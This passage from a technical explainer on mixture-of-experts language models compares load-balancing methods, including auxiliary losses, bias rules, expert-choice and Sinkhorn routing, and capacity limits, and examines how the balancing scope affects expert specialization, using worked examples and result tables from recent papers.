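Suppose experts A and B are on one device and C and D are on another. If the experts receive 450, 50, 250 and 250 tokens, the devices do equal work, but B gets far less training than A. If A and B instead split one batch evenly, and C and D split the next, every expert gets the same amount of training, but one device is idle during each batch.

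Shazeer and colleagues used two losses to balance the experts. An importance loss equalized the total weight the router gave each expert, and a load loss equalized the number of tokens each expert received. Experts with equal total weight can still receive different numbers of tokens, because one may receive a few tokens with large weights and another many tokens with small ones.

| Weight of importance loss | Weight of load loss | Perplexity | Load of busiest expert, relative to average |
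|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 39.8 | 17.8 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 35.6 | 1.47 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 35.7 | 1.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 35.7 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 35.7 | 1.07 |

Any of these losses was enough to prevent collapse, and balancing the loads further did not improve the predictions. The difference between 1.47 and 1.07 still matters for the hardware, because the other devices may have to wait for the one with the busiest expert.

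Some developers therefore balance the load across devices separately from the load across experts. According to Li, DeepSeek-V2 had separate loss terms for balancing experts, devices and communication, and DeepSeek-V3 copies busy experts onto extra devices when the model is in use. Copying spreads the work more evenly without changing which expert processes a token.

Another method places experts in groups, one per device, and selects the same number from each group for every token. Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, warn that this can produce redundant experts, because every group trains on a similar mixture of tokens and may learn the same functions. Their method balances the groups but trains the router to choose more decisively among the experts.

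### The load-balancing loss

Most load-balancing losses follow the form that Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, used for a model with one active expert per token. For a batch of $T$ tokens and $N$ experts, it is

$$L_{\text{bal}}=\alpha N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i, \qquad P_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_x p_i(x)$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of tokens sent to expert $i$, and $p_i(x)$ is the probability the router assigns to expert $i$ for token $x$, using a softmax over all $N$ experts. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the loss.

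The gradient runs through $P_i$ because $f_i$ is a count. A small change in a score usually leaves every selection as it was, so the gradient of $f_i$ is zero, and when a selection does change, $f_i$ jumps. The probabilities change smoothly with the scores. Training therefore treats $f_i$ as a constant that determines how strongly to push down $P_i$. For one token, the gradient on the score of expert $j$ is

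$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{bal}}}{\partial s_j}=\frac{\alpha N}{T}\,p_j\Bigl(f_j-\sum_i f_i\,p_i\Bigr)$$

The sum is the average load of the experts, weighted by their probabilities on this token. The loss lowers the scores of experts whose load is above this average and raises the scores of the rest.

The next table gives the loss for four experts with $\alpha=1$, assuming the router assigns every token the same probabilities in the two collapsed cases.

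| Router | Shares of tokens $f_i$ | Average probabilities $P_i$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 |
| Collapsed and confident | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 3.88 |
| Collapsed but nearly undecided | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24 | 1.12 |

The loss in the last row is close to its balanced value, even though one expert receives every token. The loss can even fall slightly below 1 if the router picks the busiest expert by narrow margins and the others by wide ones. Equal use gives the lowest loss only if the probabilities follow the loads. A low loss is therefore weak evidence of balance, and engineers should also check the loads.

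The confident router has a higher loss than the undecided one but a weaker gradient, because the gradient on the first expert's score is proportional to $p_1(1-p_1)$. This factor is 0.03 for the confident router and 0.20 for the undecided one. This suggests that a collapse is easier to prevent early in training than to undo after the router has become confident.

Fedus and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which balanced the loads quickly without interfering with the main objective. Shazeer and colleagues had solved the missing gradient differently, by replacing the count with the probability that the router would select the expert again if it drew new random noise for that expert's score. This probability also changes smoothly.

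### The objection to balancing gradients

The load-balancing loss changes the router for reasons unrelated to predicting text. If one expert is best at chemical formulas and a batch contains many of them, the loss lowers that expert's scores anyway. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting updates interference gradients. In the paper's tests, giving the loss a small weight $\alpha$ left the loads uneven, while a large $\alpha$ clearly worsened the predictions.

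Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, examined how these gradients change the router. In their models, a token's prediction error updates only the router rows of the experts that processed it, so each row gradually comes to summarize its own expert's tokens. The load-balancing loss depends on the probabilities of all experts, so it moves every row along the vector of every token. If the tokens share an average direction, all the rows can acquire a component along it.

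They trained two models with a billion parameters each, one with a load-balancing loss and one with the bias rule described below. In three layers, the average cosine similarity between router rows was 0.57 to 0.63 with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 with the bias rule. The loss may not be the only cause, because the first model also had a router z-loss, which penalizes large scores and also sends gradients to every row. Similar rows are not necessarily harmful, since adding the same vector to every row changes all scores equally without changing which experts are selected, so the model's predictions are a more direct test of harm.

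### Loss-free balancing

Wang and colleagues avoid the extra gradient by giving each expert a bias $b_i$, which starts at zero. At each training step:

1. The router adds each expert's bias to its score and selects the $k$ experts with the highest sums.
2. The layer weights the outputs of these experts by their original scores, without the bias.
3. After the batch, the training program counts the tokens $c_i$ that each expert received. It lowers the bias of every expert above the average $\bar c$ by a fixed amount $u$ and raises the others by the same amount:

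$$b_i \leftarrow b_i+u\,\operatorname{sign}(\bar c-c_i)$$

The bias has no gradient and affects only which experts are selected. It depends on earlier batches because using the load of the current sequence would let information about later tokens affect the routing of earlier ones.

Suppose expert 1 scores 0.1 higher than expert 2 on every token. The two can receive equal loads only once expert 2's bias is 0.1 higher than expert 1's. With $u=0.001$, the gap between the biases can grow by at most 0.002 per step, so this takes at least 50 steps. Wang and colleagues found that a rate ten times lower adapted too slowly early in training, while one ten times higher made the loads fluctuate later.

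They compared the rule with a load-balancing loss in models of two sizes.

| Parameters | Rule | Perplexity | Excess load of busiest expert over average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Load-balancing loss | 9.56 | 72% |
| 1 billion | Bias | 9.50 | 4% |
| 3 billion | Load-balancing loss | 7.97 | 52% |
| 3 billion | Bias | 7.92 | 4% |

The bias balanced the experts far better than the loss did, but it improved perplexity by less than 1%. These models computed each expert's score separately, with a sigmoid function. With softmax, which makes the scores depend on one another, perplexity was almost the same (9.604 with the loss and 9.599 with the bias).

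*Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-V3 uses the same rule, measuring load over the whole training batch.

Ahrac and colleagues also found a small advantage for the bias. They included a router that doesn't learn by gradient descent. It keeps a running average of the tokens each expert has received and sends a new token to the experts whose averages are most similar to it, after adding biases.

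| Rule | Perplexity on training text | Excess load of busiest expert |
|---|---|---|
| Load-balancing loss and z-loss | 15.09 | 53% |
| Bias and weak sequence-wise loss | 15.03 | 10% |
| Bias | 15.01 | 8% |
| Running averages and bias | 15.40 | 4% |

The most evenly loaded model made the worst predictions, so the remaining imbalance in the others was not what limited them.

Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, report the opposite ranking, with a load-balancing loss ahead of the bias. In models with 10.3 billion parameters, the average score on seven tasks was 0.6625 with the loss and 0.6431 with the bias. The bias also did worse in models with 746 million parameters, at two update rates. The larger model used an update rate of $u = 0.01$, which Wang and colleagues had found too high, although Teng and colleagues say that they tuned it separately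 for a larger batch. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) attributes to DeepSeek the finding that the bias alone is not enough and works better with a weak load-balancing loss, but in the table above, adding such a loss made almost no difference. The best rule may therefore depend on the scoring function, the update rate and the rest of the training setup.

Loss-free balancing only partly resolves the objection about gradients. It removes the extra gradient but still pushes experts toward equal use. The bias sends some tokens to experts that the router scored lower, and those experts then learn from them through the ordinary prediction loss.

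Teng and colleagues also object that equal traffic does not make experts competent. Their method keeps the load-balancing loss but gives more weight to the prediction errors of experts with high losses. It raised the larger model's average score from 0.6625 to 0.6767.

### Letting experts choose tokens

In expert-choice routing, experts choose tokens instead of the reverse, much like the equal quotas for latents. Each expert ranks all $T$ tokens in a batch or sequence by score and takes the highest $kT/N$, so every expert has exactly the same load without a balancing loss or a bias term. Tokens can receive different numbers of experts, and some may receive none.

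Letting experts choose tokens is a problem for language models because they have to predict each token from earlier ones only. Suppose an expert takes the two highest-scoring tokens from "the river flooded Seoul", and "river" is one of them unless "Seoul" scores higher. Whether the expert processes "river" then depends on a later word. During training, the model can use this to get information about the words it is supposed to predict, but those words do not exist yet when it generates text.

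Wang and colleagues calculated how much information the selection can carry. With a share $R=k/N$ of the experts active on average, each layer can transmit more than

$$k\log_2\frac{1-R}{R}$$

bits per token. For 16 experts with 2 active, this is 5.6 bits per layer, or about 50 bits over 9 layers. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15 bits.

They also found signs of such leakage in a 2-billion-parameter model. When the experts chose from blocks of 512 tokens instead of 8,192, the loss fell by about 10%. The drop disappeared when they shuffled tokens between blocks before the selection, as expected if the model had been using information about later tokens.

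This makes the expert-choice result in *Self-Routing* hard to interpret. Expert choice beat the load-balancing loss by only 0.004, and leakage could account for that if the experts chose among tokens from the same text. In OLMoE, expert choice processed tokens about 20% faster, but letting tokens choose experts gave better performance after training on the same number of tokens.

### Assignment and Sinkhorn routing

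Assignment routing matches all tokens to experts at once, seeking the highest total score while giving each expert the same number of tokens. A token's expert again depends on the other tokens in the batch. As Li explains, the BASE Layers method used this rule in training, but solving the assignment problem is complex and fits poorly with generating one token at a time.

Sinkhorn routing approximates such an assignment. It turns the scores into a table of positive numbers, with a row per token and a column per expert, then alternately rescales the columns so that their totals are equal and the rows so that each row sums to one. In this example, both tokens initially prefer expert 1.

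| | Token A: expert 1, expert 2 | Token B: expert 1, expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| After rescaling the columns | 0.57, 0.33 | 0.43, 0.67 |
| After rescaling the rows | 0.63, 0.37 | 0.39, 0.61 |
| After many rounds | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.38, 0.62 |

Token B moves to expert 2 because its preference for expert 1 was weaker than token A's. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) used a version called S-BASE, which greatly reduced the imbalance between devices. *DeepSeek-V4* runs 20 rounds of the same procedure to stabilize the connections between layers, not to choose experts.

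### Capacity limits and dropped tokens

Even a router that is balanced on average sends uneven numbers of tokens to the experts in a single batch. Many systems therefore reserve a fixed number of places per expert:

$$\text{capacity}=\frac{\text{tokens in batch}}{\text{number of experts}}\times\text{capacity factor}$$

With 1,024 tokens, 8 experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert can process up to 160 tokens. If the router sends 200 tokens to one expert, the layer drops 40, and their vectors pass unchanged to the next layer. The capacity limit protects the hardware from overload, but it doesn't send any tokens to idle experts.

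Fedus and colleagues typically lost fewer than 1% of tokens in this way. In one comparison, lowering the factor from 2 to 1 raised the speed from 860 to 1,000 examples per second and left the prediction loss almost unchanged (it went from 1.554 to 1.561). *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* used a factor of 2 and dropped excess tokens at random during training, but let the experts process every token during evaluation. *Slicing and Dicing* notes that a factor of 2 leaves at least half of the reserved places empty. "Dropless" methods, such as the one OLMoE uses, avoid both dropped tokens and empty places with programs that can process a different number of tokens for each expert.

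### Balancing in the open models of 2026

Hernanz collected the rules that recent open models use.

| Model | Balancing rule |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Bias and a weak load-balancing loss |
| GLM-5.3 | Bias and a load-balancing loss |
| MiMo-V2.6 | Bias |
| Kimi K3 | Bias calculated from the previous batch's scores |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Load-balancing loss |
| IQuest-Q1 | Not stated |

Four of the six use a bias, and two of those four combine it with a loss. The Kimi team calculates each bias directly because, according to its report, fixed steps adapt slowly or oscillate. DeepSeek-V4's additional loss prevents extreme imbalance within single sequences. The model's first three mixture-of-experts layers use hash routing, in which a fixed rule, rather than a learned one, assigns experts according to the token's identity. This rule cannot collapse during training, but it may still overload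 the experts assigned to very common tokens.

These rules do not always work. Early runs of Laguna M.1 used a load-balancing loss, but from about 450 billion tokens onwards the experts in the first three mixture-of-experts layers collapsed, one layer after another, until training failed. Experts also collapsed in early runs of Trinity Large. Its developers then made six changes at once, so it is unclear which helped. Nemotron 3 Ultra used both a balancing bias and a load-balancing loss, yet the load of the busiest expert in its first mixture-of-experts layer rose from 4.8 times the average early in training to about 12 times by 12 trillion tokens. In the median layer, the busiest expert's load stayed near 1.2 times the average.

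Hernanz's experiments suggest one reason the first of these layers is difficult. These used small models with 55 and 108 million active parameters and compared the older AdamW optimizer with Muon, which most leading open mixture-of-experts models now use. With Muon, the gap between the highest and lowest bias in the first mixture-of-experts layer grew from 0.084 to 0.194 on average, while the other layers changed much less. Soon after training began, the busiest expert in this layer received four to seven times an equal share.

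The cause resembles the one that kills many latents before training. A large average in the router's inputs makes it give the same experts high scores for all tokens. In the smaller model, the average cosine similarity between these inputs was about 0.4 with Muon and 0.07 with AdamW. The bias took hundreds of steps to cancel this effect. When Hernanz subtracted the batch average from the inputs during the first 3,000 steps, the overload disappeared and the loss changed by less than 0.003. Mean-centring can therefore help routers as well as SAEs, although two other training setups produced an even larger gap between biases without a shared direction in the inputs.

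## Balancing within a sequence or across the whole batch

Every balancing rule is designed to equalize the experts' loads over some set of tokens, called the balancing scope. The scope can be a single sequence, the few sequences that one device processes at a time, or the whole batch used for one weight update. The choice affects what an expert can specialize in.

Suppose a router sends each token to one of four experts. It splits a code sequence equally between experts 1 and 2, and a prose sequence of the same length equally between experts 3 and 4. The router is confident, so its average probabilities match the experts' shares of tokens. With $\alpha=1$, the load-balancing loss, which multiplies these probabilities by the shares, has the following values.

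| Tokens counted | Shares of the four experts | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both sequences | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 |
| Code sequence only | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Prose sequence only | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 |

The loss is 1, its balanced value, when computed over both sequences together, but 2 when computed on each sequence separately, so per-sequence balancing penalizes perfect specialization. A router that spreads each sequence evenly over all four experts has a loss of 1 either way. Balancing across the whole batch therefore allows specialization by subject but doesn't reward it.

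Per-sequence balancing still allows some specialization. For example, one expert could process all punctuation without unbalancing the load, because nearly every sequence contains punctuation. But balancing within each sequence discourages specialization in things that differ between sequences, such as subject or language.

The penalty shrinks quickly as the scope grows. Suppose the text has $D$ equally common domains, each with its own group of equally used experts, and each sequence comes from a random domain. Over $m$ sequences, the expected loss is

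$$1+\frac{D-1}{m}$$

With eight domains, this is 8 for one sequence, 2.75 for four, 1.44 for 16, 1.11 for 64 and 1.01 for 512. Most of the benefit should therefore come from the first few doublings of the number of sequences.

### How the scope becomes narrow

Developers have often used a narrow scope without meaning to. During training, each device processes a micro-batch of only a few sequences. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, point out that most open-source training programs computed the balancing loss separately for each micro-batch and then averaged the results. The text in a micro-batch also tends to come from one domain, which makes it even less varied than its size suggests.

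The remedy needs little communication because the devices exchange just their token counts, one number per expert. Each device then computes the loss from its own average probabilities and each expert's share of the tokens in the whole batch. With those shares fixed, the loss is linear in the average probabilities, so averaging it over devices gives exactly the loss for the whole batch.

If there are too few devices to process a batch at once, they work through it in several rounds and keep a running total of the counts. The totals are approximate because the early rounds use counts from only part of the batch. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) warns that people use "global load balancing" for several scopes, and that changing the scope changes the training objective even if the model, data and optimizer stay the same.

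### Predictions and specialization at different scopes

Qiu and colleagues compared balancing scopes in models of three sizes, trained on up to 400 billion tokens. The smallest model had 64 experts per layer and the other two had 160. Each model routed every token to four of these experts, plus shared experts. Perplexity is averaged over eight held-out text collections.

| Total parameters | Training tokens | Narrow scope (sequences) | Perplexity | Wide scope (sequences) | Perplexity |
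|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 | 8.167 | 512 | 8.038 |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 2 | 7.383 | 512 | 7.198 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 | 5.778 | 512 | 5.603 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 | 5.862 | 128, with running total | 5.779 |

The wider scope lowered perplexity by 1.4% to 3%. In the 15-billion-parameter model, the score on a set of school math problems rose from 48.1 to 54.3, while the score on a Chinese exam stayed the same. The gains slowed beyond a scope of about 128 sequences, which is roughly consistent with the formula above. Widening the scope from 2 to 8 sequences helped more than increasing the number of experts per token from four to six, even though the extra experts require far more computation.

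Scope mattered even more for the bias rule. With this rule, the smallest model's perplexity fell from 8.521 at a scope of 4 to 8.080 at a scope of 512, compared with 8.038 for the load-balancing loss at the same scope. Differences in scope could therefore explain some of the conflicting comparisons between the two methods.

Global balancing also made the experts more specialized by domain. With micro-batch balancing, the router selected most experts about equally often on English literature, and no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics. With global balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Chinese law, Chinese literature and other Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts, but few of those experts were among the most used for code.

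The router also gave its selected experts higher scores in every layer. Since the auxiliary losses push the scores towards equality, Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that routing followed the prediction task more closely. But they measured specialization mainly by how often the router selected each expert, and acknowledge that they did not test it more rigorously. An expert that the router often selects for mathematics may still process many other things.

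### Variety, penalty strength and timing

A wide scope contains more tokens and more varied ones, so the gains might come from less noisy counts. To separate the two effects, Qiu and colleagues computed the expert shares from a random sample of tokens from the whole batch, with the sample the same size as one micro-batch.

| Tokens used for the expert shares | Perplexity, 120 billion training tokens | Perplexity, 400 billion training tokens |
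|---|---|---|
| One micro-batch | 8.167 | 7.383 |
| Random sample of the same size | 8.041 | 7.214 |
| Whole batch | 8.038 | 7.198 |

The random sample produced 98% of the improvement in the shorter training run and 91% in the longer one. The improvement therefore comes mainly from variety, and sample size contributes little.

Micro-batch balancing may also be too strong, but weakening it recovered only about a tenth of the gain from a wide scope. Reducing its weight from 0.008 to 0.004 lowered perplexity from 8.167 to 8.154, and reducing it further to 0.001 gave 8.159.

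Qiu and colleagues also changed the scope partway through training runs of 100,000 steps.

| Scope in sequences | Step of the change | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | None | 7.383 |
| 2, then 512 | 50,000 | 7.322 |
| 2, then 512 | 30,000 | 7.297 |
| 2, then 512 | 10,000 | 7.283 |
| 512 throughout | None | 7.199 |
| 512, then 2 | 50,000 | 7.373 |

Waiting until just a tenth of the way through training to widen the scope lost almost half of the improvement. This fits earlier findings, including those from OLMoE, that routing settles early. But narrowing the scope halfway through training erased nearly all of the benefit, so routing can still change after that. Late in training, a router apparently loses specialization more easily than it gains it.

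### The cost in speed

A batch can be balanced as a whole while individual devices receive very uneven work. In the 43-billion-parameter model, a training step took 1.55 seconds with micro-batch balancing and 1.64 seconds with balancing over the wider scope, which is 5.8% slower. Communication accounted for about one percentage point of the slowdown, and most of the rest came from uneven loads within micro-batches.

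Adding a micro-batch loss with 1% of the global loss's weight from step 20,000 onwards reduced the time to 1.59 seconds. Perplexity rose from 5.779 to 5.795, still below the 5.862 of micro-batch balancing alone. The combination kept about four-fifths of the improvement in perplexity and removed more than half of the slowdown.

Other developers also balance load across the whole batch. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) lists Qwen3 as a model trained with a global loss. According to the *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025), Sigma-MoE-Tiny's developers also chose a global loss, to encourage specialization.

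### A test with known domains

In ordinary text, nobody knows which expert should process which token. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, therefore built a training set for which they could define a good assignment. It contains equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. They chose languages with different scripts so that even a single token would usually reveal its language. The model has one mixture-of-experts layer with 32 experts, four of which process each token, so each of the eight languages can have four experts of its own.

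Some tokens, such as digits and punctuation marks, occur in every language. To separate these from language-specific tokens, the researchers trained a small classifier to guess the language from a single token alone. They treated the half of all tokens that it classified correctly and most confidently as language-specific. Their reference router sends these tokens only to the four experts for their language and learns where to send the rest.

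The reference router gave a lower prediction loss than any learned router tested. Assigning every token by language did worse than learned routing. Specialization by language therefore helps on this data, but only for tokens that clearly belong to one language.

The testbed has two measures. Routing purity measures specialization, and expert utilization measures how evenly the router uses the experts:

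$$\text{purity}=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\max_d\frac{f_i^d}{f_i}, \qquad \text{utilization}=\sum_{i=1}^{E}\min\!\left(f_i,\frac{1}{E}\right)$$

Here $E$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is expert $i$'s share of all routed tokens, and $f_i^d$ is the part of that share from language $d$. Purity is the share of an expert's language-specific tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over experts. It is 1 if every expert processes a single language and 1/8 if every expert processes all eight equally. Utilization is 1 if all experts have equal loads and 0.5 if half of them split all the tokens equally.

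In the example with code and prose, both routers have a utilization of 1, so load measurements alone cannot distinguish them. The specialized router has a purity of 1, while the one that mixes the sequences has a purity of 0.5.

### Scope against method

Falke and colleagues trained 98 configurations of a model with 270 million parameters. They varied the strength of balancing, its scope (from one sequence to the full batch of 64) and the method (a load-balancing loss, a bias, Sinkhorn routing or exact assignment). Each sequence contained only one language.

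With a scope of one sequence, weakening the load-balancing loss raised purity and lowered utilization almost linearly. Larger scopes allowed more of both. The choice of method mattered much less than the scope, and all four methods worked well when the scope was large enough.

Configurations that combined high purity with high utilization also tended to predict text better. The rank correlation between the combined measure and the prediction loss was $-0.80$, where $-1$ would mean that a higher combined measure always came with a lower loss. When the researchers trained the same configurations on Dolma3, an ordinary training mixture, the correlation between the testbed measure and the loss on Dolma3 was only $-0.28$. They attribute the weaker correlation to noise at small scale and to the unequal domains of ordinary text. Small models could also gain less from specialization when the domains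 are less distinct.

Capacity limits removed the advantage of a large scope. They apply to the tokens on one device, which may all come from one domain. In the code sequence from the example, a capacity factor of 1.25 limits each expert to 31.25% of the tokens, but experts 1 and 2 each receive 50%, so the layer would drop 37.5% of the sequence. In the testbed, stricter limits lowered the highest purity any configuration reached, and the best predictions then came from strong balancing over a small scope, because the harm from dropping tokens outweighed the benefit of specialization.

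To test scope at a larger scale, the researchers trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of Dolma3. Scopes of 4, 16 and 64 sequences all gave a utilization of about 0.96, but the prediction loss fell as the scope grew, especially on specialized collections such as mathematics and scientific papers. This supports the claim that a wider scope allowed more useful specialization, but only indirectly, because measuring routing purity requires known domains and Dolma3 has none.

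Two further experiments suggest that one balancing target may not suit every model or layer. When Falke and colleagues divided the same total capacity into more and smaller experts, the best predictions came with lower utilization. In every configuration of a deeper model, the first mixture-of-experts layer had low purity, while the last had high purity and high utilization. The researchers suggest setting the strength or scope of balancing separately for each layer, but did not test this.

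### Domains of unequal size

The testbed makes its eight languages equally common so that balancing does not conflict with specialization. It therefore does not test unequal frequencies, a problem that balancing across the whole batch instead of within each sequence does not solve.

Suppose one language makes up half of the text and the other seven share the rest equally. If each language still has four experts, the load-balancing loss over the whole batch is

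$$8\left[\left(\tfrac12\right)^2+7\left(\tfrac1{14}\right)^2\right]\approx 2.29$$

even though every expert is perfectly pure. For equal loads, the common language would need 16 experts and the other seven would have to share the remaining 16, so some experts would process several languages.

The experiments also included slightly mismatched numbers, with seven languages for 32 experts and eight for 40, and scope remained the most important factor. But these mismatches are small compared with the differences in how often ordinary subjects appear. A version of the testbed with one language 50 times as common as another would show how much specialization global balancing prevents.

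Balance over a mixture also depends on its proportions. If code grows from 50% to 80% of the text in the first example, each code expert's load rises from 25% to 40%, and each prose expert's falls to 10%. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Relax Within, Balance Across*, found this effect in models that process both images and text. Let $q^I$ and $q^T$ be the lists of expert loads for image and text tokens, and $a$ the share of image tokens. If the loads are equal at a share of $a_0$, their deviation from equality at any other share is

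$$(a-a_0)\,(q^I-q^T)$$

The formula assumes that the router treats each kind of token the same way, whatever share of the tokens that kind makes up. In one model with four experts per layer, balancing all tokens together made the image and text loads largely cancel each other (correlation $-0.95$). Changing the image resolution alone then changed the imbalance more than fivefold.

Wu and colleagues instead balanced image tokens and text tokens separately, while allowing individual images to favour different experts. The loads became much more stable, and the average task scores of four models stayed within 0.3 points of their scores under ordinary balancing. But separate balancing discourages experts that process only images or only text, as per-sequence balancing discourages experts for code. Developers who want stable loads under changing inputs may have to give up some specialization.

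### Can balanced experts be specialized?

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, argue that balancing limits how much each expert is used and not what it learns. They support this with a proof that equal loads are compatible with separate regions of input for each expert. It assumes one active expert per token and a batch that divides evenly among the experts:

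1. Choose any direction in the space of activation vectors.
2. Sort the tokens by their position along this direction.
3. Cut the sorted list into as many equal blocks as there are experts.
4. Place a flat boundary between each block and the next.

Each expert then has its own connected region, which overlaps no other and contains exactly an equal share of the tokens. The proof refutes the claim that equal loads always force experts to process overlapping sets of inputs.

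The regions need not correspond to concepts, because the direction used to divide the tokens is arbitrary. Suppose a batch contains 60 code tokens and 40 prose tokens, and two experts divide it. Even if the direction separates code from prose perfectly, giving each expert 50 tokens puts 10 code tokens with the prose. The experts then have separate regions and equal loads, but one of them processes both kinds of text.

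An existence proof also doesn't show that training will find such a solution. The boundaries in the proof suit one batch and may divide the next unevenly. An ordinary router without biases may be unable to produce them, because doubling a token's vector doubles all its scores and so selects the same experts, while a boundary in the proof can separate a vector from its double. If many balanced solutions exist, the load-balancing loss doesn't favor those with meaningful regions.

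### Losses that reward specialization directly

Researchers have therefore added losses that push experts apart. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, combined the load-balancing loss with two others. If $o_{ij}$ is the output of expert $j$ for token $i$, $s_{ij}$ its weight and $\bar s_j$ its average weight over $N$ tokens, these are essentially

$$L_o=\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq k}\frac{(o_{ij}\cdot o_{ik})^2}{\lVert o_{ik}\rVert^2}, \qquad L_v=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_{ij}-\bar s_j)^2$$

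The orthogonality loss $L_o$ is lowest when the experts selected for the same token have perpendicular outputs. The variance loss $L_v$ falls when each expert's weight varies more from token to token, which encourages the router to weight experts unequally for each token. The load can still be balanced. If the router gives two experts the weights (0.9, 0.1) for one token and (0.1, 0.9) for another, each expert's total weight is 1, the same as if every weight were 0.5.

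Guo and colleagues fine-tuned three existing models, each with about 16 billion parameters, on 11 benchmarks. Their losses gave the highest average score in 29 of the 33 pairings of model and benchmark. They also reduced the overlap between experts by up to 45%, while the loads stayed about as balanced as with the load-balancing loss alone. The loads were still uneven, though. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the busiest expert carried about 3.5 times the average load, compared with 7.1 times without the load-balancing loss.

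Removing all the auxiliary losses also gave better results than keeping only the load-balancing loss. The scope of balancing may explain this, because the researchers fine-tuned separately for each benchmark. If all the training examples concern mathematics, even a global batch contains only one domain, and balancing spreads mathematics over every expert.

Hu and colleagues tested these losses and two of their own by training models from scratch. One of the new losses penalizes similar internal activations in experts that process the same token. The other encourages consistent routing paths, so that the expert selected in one layer predicts the expert selected in the next. The table gives perplexity for models without shared experts.

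| Losses | 0.4 billion parameters | 1.1 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load balancing only | 14.01 | 12.50 | 9.68 |
| With the losses of Guo and colleagues | 14.27 | 12.71 | 9.84 |
| With the losses of Hu and colleagues | 13.75 | 12.27 | 9.48 |
| With router z-loss | 13.80 | 12.33 | 9.52 |

Guo and colleagues' losses made predictions worse at every size, so their success in fine-tuning did not carry over to training from scratch. Hu and colleagues' losses helped, but only slightly more than the router z-loss, which only keeps the scores small. Combining the two gave the best results. None of these losses requires an expert to represent one concept. Two experts can write in perpendicular directions on every token they share while each still processes a mixture of unrelated subjects.

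*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) encouraged specialization by subject more directly. During training, the router averages each expert's probability over a document and selects a pool of experts with the highest averages. Every token in the document must use experts from that pool. The pool size varies randomly between documents so that the finished model can work with different numbers of experts.

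This rule conflicts with micro-batch balancing, which spreads each document over many experts, and combining the two made training unstable. Balancing across devices largely removed the conflict, because different documents could use different pools. The resulting 14-billion-parameter model was trained on a trillion tokens, and its experts formed groups for subjects such as mathematics and code. Keeping only the most relevant quarter of the experts for each subject reduced accuracy by about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 points in a standard model. Keeping only an eighth reduced it by 3 points, compared with 15. The full model was about as good as the standard one on general knowledge questions but slightly worse on most other tests.

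The standard model apparently also used global balancing, yet its experts mostly followed surface patterns such as prepositions and punctuation. Qiu and colleagues saw clearer specialization by domain with global balancing alone, but they measured it by counting how often the router selected each expert. Removing the other experts is a stricter test, because the router can select one expert most often for mathematics even when solving the problems still requires many others.

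## What experts come to represent

Routing counts show which tokens an expert processes but not what it represents. Suppose an expert often processes closing brackets in LaTeX. It might specialize in mathematics, in brackets, or in closing whatever is open. Or it might handle a region of activation space that contains these brackets along with many unrelated tokens and has no human name. All of these descriptions fit the same counts, and each has supporters.

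### Domains and tokens

The OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 papers found that texts from different domains use clearly different sets of experts. Studies of the earlier models OpenMoE and Mixtral found that routing depended mostly on the token itself or on syntax.

Training may explain part of the disagreement. *Seeing but Not Thinking* notes that OpenMoE balanced its experts within each micro-batch, which discourages specialization by domain. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) suspect that Mixtral's experts specialized little because they started as copies of a single dense network (one without experts).

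What experts represent also depends on the layer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a programming context. In the first layer, the word activated mostly the same experts in both contexts, but the overlap fell in later layers. The same happened with a six-token sentence in an everyday and a medical context. These are only two examples, but they suggest that routing depends on the token in early layers and increasingly on the context in later ones.

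Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked inside the experts for domains. An expert's neurons are the values between its input matrices and its output matrix. For each neuron, they measured how much it writes to the model on texts from one domain:

$$I=\lVert v\rVert\sqrt{\sum_t (g_t\,a_t)^2}$$

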